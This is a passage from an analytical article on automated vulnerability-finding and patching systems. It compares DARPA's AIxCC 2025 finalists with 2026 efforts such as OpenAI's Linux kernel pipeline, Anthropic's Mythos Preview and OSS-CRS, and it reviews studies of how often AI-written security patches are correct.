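DARPA's figure of about $152 per "competition task" is also hard to interpret, because DARPA does not define a task. The teams spent about $355,000 in total, or roughly $960 per team for each challenge project. Dividing the total by the 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, which includes the cost of finding the flaw and of all unsuccessful work. RoboDuck's cost per patch was lower, at about $1,600. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which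 range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost per correct patch is a fairer comparison, and it is still within that range.

### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup almost stopped scoring after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth, while Atlantis scored in all seven.

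The probable cause was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm this, because teams had sent the organisers only selected logs.

Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster found almost as many flaws as Atlantis but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its work. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, without reporting an error.

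RoboDuck also lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier. Without accuracy penalties, it would have taken second place with 227 points to Buttercup's 220. The final scores are therefore a poor measure of which system was best at finding and repairing flaws. Mayhem stopped working during the 2016 contest and still won, but a system that stopped in 2025 missed the remaining points.

### How much did language models add to fuzzing?

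To see how many flaws older methods could find, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on every harness that led to a planted flaw. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws.

This figure slightly overstates fuzzing's performance, because the experiment left out harnesses with no flaws to find and did not involve handling many projects at once. Some targets were also easy by design, since the organisers had included several groups of C flaws mainly to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

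The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to language models. Their best evidence is that FuzzingBrain found several of these flaws using only ordinary fuzzing and language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the change to the code narrowed the search. Others could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or by text that would still be dangerous after the program decoded it. A language model can meet such conditions by reading the code and working out what input the program expects.

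The finalists also missed flaws for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran theirs only once and discarded a valid proof. Neither the finalists nor plain fuzzing found two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data. Triggering them required encryption or similar calculations that language models kept getting wrong.

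### How good the patches were

Patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% for FuzzingBrain to 100% for Artiphishell. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but only 11 of its patches were counted, so its perfect record is weak evidence. The low rates for FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck came mostly from bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Atlantis (83.8%) and Buttercup (79.2%) better show what a working system could do, though about one in five of their patches was wrong.

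Automatic checks miss many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents a working proof of each planted flaw. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running a model from early 2025. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts accepted them for only 33. The other, taken from Atlantis, produced patches that passed the checks for 57 flaws, and experts accepted them for 31.

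Some of the rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop instead of correcting the error that caused it. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which the library's tests did not cover.

Together, the two agents correctly patched 36 flaws. The finalists patched 16 others that the agents could not, but missed nine of the 36. One of the nine was in Wireshark, where compiling took up most of the 30 minutes Atlantis allowed for a repair.

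Finalists occasionally fixed flaws they had not found. Shadowsocks, a program for encrypted connections, contained the same mistake in five places in one long function. Three systems patched instances they had no proof of, in some cases because they recognised the pattern and corrected it throughout.

### What the organisers still supplied

All the scored projects came from or were added to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each came with build instructions, tools that detect memory errors and other faults, and at least one harness. One project had 55. The semifinal had used a separate setup for each project, which took teams a lot of engineering to support.

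The five unscored projects were the ones without a harness. The finalists also depended on builds that followed the usual pattern. Apache PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, instead downloaded its own copy of a fuzzer, bypassing the versions that some finalists had modified.

People helped in other ways before the scored round. The organisers ran three unscored practice rounds, after which teams could fix their systems, and negotiated usage limits for Anthropic's models that were more than four times higher than the standard ones. None of this broke DARPA's rules, but Zhang and colleagues list "full autonomy" as a goal for future contests, meaning systems that write their own harnesses and work with any build system.

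## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition

DARPA's definition requires a machine to find flaws, prove them, patch them, and run without human help. The main test case from 2026 is a group of AI agents that OpenAI ran against the Linux kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system. The group probably meets all four requirements, although people reviewed its results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

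The table compares it with three other projects. Mythos Preview is a language model from Anthropic. Patch the Planet is a programme in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to help open-source projects. OSS-CRS is software for running the 2025 contest's systems outside the contest.

| Project | Finds flaws | Proves them | Patches them | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's kernel pipeline | Yes | Yes, with working exploits | Yes, as drafts | Reviewed results before reporting them |
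| Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | No patching step | Checked reports before sending them |
| Patch the Planet | With engineers | With engineers | With engineers | Worked alongside the models throughout |
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS | Yes | Yes, with inputs that trigger the flaw | Yes | Reviewed patches before sending them |

### OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an autonomous pipeline that finds, exploits and patches vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in October to look for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the pipeline's agents used a specialised security model that OpenAI had not released.

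The first agents, called scouts, picked out the parts of the kernel most worth examining. This narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and discarded the false alarms.

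Exploit agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into working attacks on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on. The pipeline also drafted patches for people to review (Leong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*).

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number left after each stage:

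| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits, each with a drafted patch | 948 |

The run cost $1.21 million in model use, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. A July run with an earlier model had found 166 flaws at about $3,100 each. The 2025 finalists spent roughly $3,600 per correct patch, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the $1,279, which leaves out the reviewers' time and covers draft patches, some of which may be wrong.

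The pipeline produced working exploits, which are much stronger proof than the crashes DARPA accepted in 2025 and closer to the standard of the 2016 final. The strength of that proof still depends on the target. OpenNET reports that 21 of the privilege escalation exploits also worked on a more heavily protected version of Linux that Google uses for a hacking contest. That is a small share of the total, but contestants had exploited that version only 26 times in all of 2026.

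The pipeline also had to decide where in the kernel to look, whereas the finalists of 2025 had harnesses to start from.

### Does human review disqualify it?

OpenAI's researchers reviewed the results before passing them to the Linux maintainers. This arguably doesn't make the pipeline less autonomous, because DARPA's rules banned human help only while an event was running. In 2025 the organisers checked the finalists' patches by hand after the systems had submitted them, and this didn't make those systems less autonomous. OpenAI's researchers likewise reviewed patches that the pipeline had already written.

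The argument against counting OpenAI's pipeline is that the machines of 2016 had to make decisions without human help. Mayhem decided whether to deploy each patch and lost points if it chose badly. OpenAI's pipeline doesn't deploy patches; a researcher decides whether a patch is good enough to send, and a maintainer decides whether it goes into the kernel. If the purpose is to make software safer, those decisions are part of the job. DARPA also named writing patches as an example of forbidden help, so a reviewer who rewrites a faulty patch is giving help that the rules prohibited.

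The first argument fits the definition better, at least in its 2025 form. The AIxCC finalists submitted patches to a referee and never installed them in anyone's software, so a system that finishes a patch without installing it can still qualify. But it should get credit only for the patches as it wrote them, before a reviewer improves them.

The number of flaws fixed so far is a poor measure of the pipeline. Radar Digital reports that after ten days of running the system and analysing its results, 61 vulnerabilities had fixes in the kernel, 43 more had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. These figures include work that Linux developers did independently and depend on how fast maintainers can read reports.

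Maintainers already receive more vulnerability reports than they can read. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, up from about 500 for several years. The maintainers of curl closed their bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to screen the pipeline's reports, even if the pipeline could have sent them itself.

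### Mythos Preview and Patch the Planet

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, meets the first two demands with very little supporting software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to test its guesses. It then reported either that it had found no bug or that it had found one, with a proof and steps to reproduce it.

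To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. The model found almost all of the flaws with no human help after the first instruction. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The batch of about a thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

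The procedure ended with a bug report, so it had no patching step. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them out. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at fixing them. But DARPA's term describes a complete system, and Mythos Preview would become part of one only if somebody added the patching and checking steps.

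Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, includes patching but relies on people throughout. OpenAI runs it with Trail of Bits, whose system Buttercup came second in the 2025 final. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week's work uncovered hundreds of bugs and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it, because the models produced many false positives. The engineers reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, reassessed the severity of each flaw and developed patches in the way each project preferred. A cyber reasoning system has to do these tasks alone, so Patch the Planet does not meet the definition.

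One of its results is relevant to the 2025 systems' dependence on ready-made harnesses. Engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, to build a complete fuzzing set-up covering dozens of entry points into a program in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would normally take at least several weeks. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, while the model chose much of what to test next.

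### The contest systems on ordinary projects

All seven AIxCC teams published their code, but more than six months later hardly anyone else could use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that the systems were tied to the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. OSS-CRS replaces this set-up with a common framework that runs on a single computer and limits how much each system can spend on language models.

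Chin and colleagues moved the three main bug-finding parts of Atlantis to this framework. Each took between about one and just over four person-days. They left out Atlantis's form of symbolic execution, which had caused compatibility problems and contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the contest.

They then ran the system on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each run had 16 processor cores, a 24-hour limit and a $50 language-model budget. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the 10 bugs, confirmed another and not yet responded about the other six.

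For each bug, a language model wrote a small patch, which the framework checked by rebuilding the program and rerunning the proof and the project's tests. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. They define a cyber reasoning system as one that works "without human intervention", so they evidently don't count this review as intervention. That supports the more lenient reading of OpenAI's case.

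The results are modest beside OpenAI's 948 flaws, but the budgets were very different. If each project needed only one run, the language models cost at most $400 in total. As in the contest, the system works only on projects set up for OSS-Fuzz with at least one harness already written.

### How often the patches are right

A patch that stops a known attack may still be a bad repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The projects' maintainers had already fixed every bug, and had added or changed tests when they did so.

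An AI agent received the faulty code and a description of the bug, but not the official fix. The patched program then had to build, complete ten runs of the proof without a related crash, pass the project's existing tests, and pass the tests that the maintainers had written for their own fix. The table shows the share of the 112 patches that passed each of the last three checks.

| Model | Proof no longer works | Existing tests | Maintainers' tests for the fix |
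|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in nine cases out of ten, but about a third of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests caught few of these failures.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how this can happen. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when given the number 9.9 and an empty list because it treated them as text. The maintainers corrected the condition that caused this. Another possible patch adds a check just before the crash and reports an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but the second rejects 9.9 together with the text "0", a combination PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number.

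The second patch closes the security hole, so a patch can fail the maintainers' tests without leaving the program open to attack. The second patch would still not meet DARPA's 2025 rules, which required a patch to preserve the program's intended function.

A full cyber reasoning system might do somewhat better than these agents, because it would have its own proof to work from. Le and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs. Showing the agent a readable proof raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95%, but the share of patches passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. For the C and C++ bugs, where the proof was usually a file of raw data, showing it to the agent changed neither figure.

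Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, reached a harsher conclusion in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026. They chose recent flaws so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. One of the six was a privilege escalation flaw in the Linux kernel, the kind that OpenAI's pipeline looked for.

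The models worked in a single attempt, in repeated attempts with feedback from a checker, or by exploring freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, some of which contained incomplete or incorrect information. Both models graded each patch, and the researchers averaged the grades after excluding attempts in which a model had looked up the official fix. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour.

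Both models had "a low rate of successful patch generation". They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers had expected the models to leave the flaw in place or create a new one more than 30% of the time, and they say the results exceeded their expectations.

Six bugs are too few to estimate a general failure rate, however many patches the models write for each. The researchers also picked bugs with complicated official fixes, and some of the failures came from deliberately poor instructions. The study is better evidence of how patches fail than of how often they fail. Its warning against highly automated repair is reasonable for difficult flaws, but the results don't justify extending it to vulnerabilities in general.

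Neither study rules out the systems of 2026, because DARPA never required most patches to be right. In the 2015 qualifying round, one partly successful repair was enough for a score above zero, and even the leading finalists of 2025 got about one patch in five wrong. But the studies make a strong case for human review, because a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches passed automatic checks much like those in OSS-CRS and then failed the maintainers' tests.

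### The term as a capability threshold

No government or forecaster appears to use "cyber reasoning system" as a formal threshold for what AI can do. DARPA used the term for entrants to its contests, and it set pass marks for the contests rather than for the term. The definition would also make a very coarse threshold. It sets no minimum for the number of flaws, their difficulty or the quality of the patches, so Atlantis running on a $50 budget and OpenAI's $1.2 million kernel run both qualify.

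AI laboratories' safety frameworks set their own thresholds for the abilities that would require extra safeguards on a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to cyber operations at scale, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its threshold by how much a model would help someone carry out high-impact attacks.

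These thresholds concern attack, and none of them requires patching, though OpenAI's "Critical" level shares DARPA's condition that the machine work alone. Leaving out patching makes sense for a framework meant to prevent harm, because requiring it would exempt models that can only attack from the safeguards.

A system can also meet DARPA's definition while being weak at attack. The 2025 finalists did not need to produce working exploits. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that its model Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that in a test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced a month later, produced 181 in the same test. Opus 4.6 could probably still have served as a cyber reasoning system with the right software around it.
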